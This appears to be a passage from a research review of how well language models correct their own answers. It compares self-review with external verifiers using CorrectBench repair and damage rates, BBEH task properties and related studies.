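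Outside information helped at least one method, Reflexion, which lost between 10 and 19 points on five of six datasets without tools and gained on all six with them. The average gains in the CorrectBench paper leave out the version without tools. But "external" correction in CorrectBench mostly means search and similar tools, so even the HumanEval results don't show what a test suite would add.

The trained methods' gains can't be compared between simple and complex tasks, because CorrectBench measures four different fine-tuned models against one shared baseline for each dataset. SuperCorrect's gain of 28.5 points on MATH, for example, includes any advantage its underlying mathematics model already had.

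### Tasks that favour self-review

Stav and colleagues looked for properties of a task, other than difficulty, that predict whether self-review will help. They used 23 types of question from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated each type on how much reasoning it needed and how easy its answers were to verify.

Average gains across the five models had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the tasks' verifiability ratings and 0.54 with their reasoning ratings, but their correlation with first-try accuracy was only 0.05. Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points and time calculations 12.7, while film recommendations, which scored low on both ratings, lost 4.3. There were clear exceptions, such as bracket-completion problems, which were the easiest to verify but gained only 3.1 points.

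Three models that began at 35% on different tasks show the same pattern. Mistral Large gained 30 points on satisfiability, DeepSeek V3.1 gained 12 on BBEH's open-ended questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost half a point on BBEH's multiple-choice questions. The models differ as well as the tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The correlation with reasoning has another possible cause. For open-ended BBEH questions, the first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", and the later prompts asked for a critique and new reasoning. A model that skipped the reasoning in its first answer would gain most on questions that needed a lot of it. Asking for full reasoning at the start might have produced much of the same improvement.

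The correlation with verifiability is easier to believe because it agrees with Bohnet and colleagues' planning results. However, Lu and colleagues found little benefit from self-checking on any of their tasks, including Sudoku. Their models only accepted or rejected answers, whereas Stav and colleagues told theirs to check every clause of the formula and correct the assignment. Self-checking may help only when a task is easy to verify and the model is told to verify it step by step.

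### With and without a verifier

Without a verifier, the gain falls to (1 − a)r − ad. If the damage rate d is 5%, the invented easy task loses about 2 points instead of gaining 3. The middling task still gains 13 points, and the hard one gains 4.

CorrectBench reports repair and damage rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three datasets, so the same calculation can be done with real figures. The last two columns are estimates because they combine the CoVe rates with the model's first-answer scores.

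| Dataset | First answer (%) | Repair rate (%) | Damage rate (%) | Gain without a verifier | Gain with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3 | 31.6 | 8.1 | 18.8 | 21.4 |
| AQUA | 81.3 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| HotpotQA | 88.3 | 52.1 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 6.1 |

Claude corrected a larger share of its errors on HotpotQA than on the other datasets, but its score barely rose because it also changed nearly as many correct answers to wrong ones. A perfect verifier would add about 6 points on each of the two easier datasets and less than 3 on GPQA. For a model that is usually right, most of a verifier's value may therefore come from identifying which answers to leave unchanged.

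That kind of damage also occurs in newer models, though not on every benchmark. Success fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues scored runs without a verdict by the first or last submission instead of the best one. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Success did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct patch kept it.

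An imperfect verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, and these false passes do the most harm on hard tasks. Balachandran and colleagues used a perfect verifier, so their results show the best-case gains from retrying hard problems.

The studies also differ on how much the feedback itself adds as tasks get harder. Lean messages helped on undergraduate and olympiad problems but not on MiniF2F, the easier set. Verma and İşcan found that feedback had no overall advantage over blind resampling on short programs. On FrontierMath, a verdict alone made no significant difference. These experiments used different models, feedback and numbers of tries, and none compared detailed feedback, self-review and blind resampling using one model on easy and hard versions of the same task.
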